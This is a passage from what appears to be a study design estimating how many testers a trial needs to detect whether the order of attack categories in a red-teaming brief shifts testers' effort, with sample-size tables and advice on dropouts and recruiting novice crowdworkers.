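n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d².

SD is how much the share varies between testers. If a tester's attempts amount to about three independent choices of category, it is 0.5 / √3, or 0.29. That is a guess, and a small pilot should replace it. The results below round up to complete squares of twelve:

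| Fall in effort per place | Share going to the top six places | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 12 |
| 10% | 65% | 36 |
| 5% | 58% | 120 |
| 3% | 55% | 324 |
| 2% | 53% | 720 |

An effect as steep as the one in the 60-tester example would be obvious almost immediately, but a trial of twelve people is too small to trust. A reasonable target is 324 testers, or 360 to allow for one in ten leaving no usable record. The two novelty experiments each recruited more than 500 people for sessions of about 35 minutes, so a university team could run a trial of this size. The full model uses exact positions instead of halves and should need somewhat fewer people. If testers tend to spend the whole session on a single category, the trial would need about three times as many.

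Detecting an effect on which category testers open first takes a larger sample. If being at the top raises a category's chance of being opened first from 8.3% to 11.3%, a gain like the one in California's nonpartisan elections, a trial would need about 670 testers to detect it. A trial with 360 testers could therefore detect a steady decline down the page but miss a small advantage for the top position.

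Testers who quit early should stay in the analysis, with zeros for the categories they never reached. Leaving out those who made little effort, as the code-review experiment did, would remove the testers the list is most likely to influence. Only testers who never opened the brief can safely be left out, because the order can't have affected them.

Crowdworkers new to red-teaming are the best group to start with. Satisficing theory predicts that order will affect them most, so if the trial finds almost no effect, organisers of expert exercises have little reason to worry about order. If the effect is large, the trial would need to be repeated with people who arrive knowing what they want to attack, to find out how much smaller the effect is among specialists.
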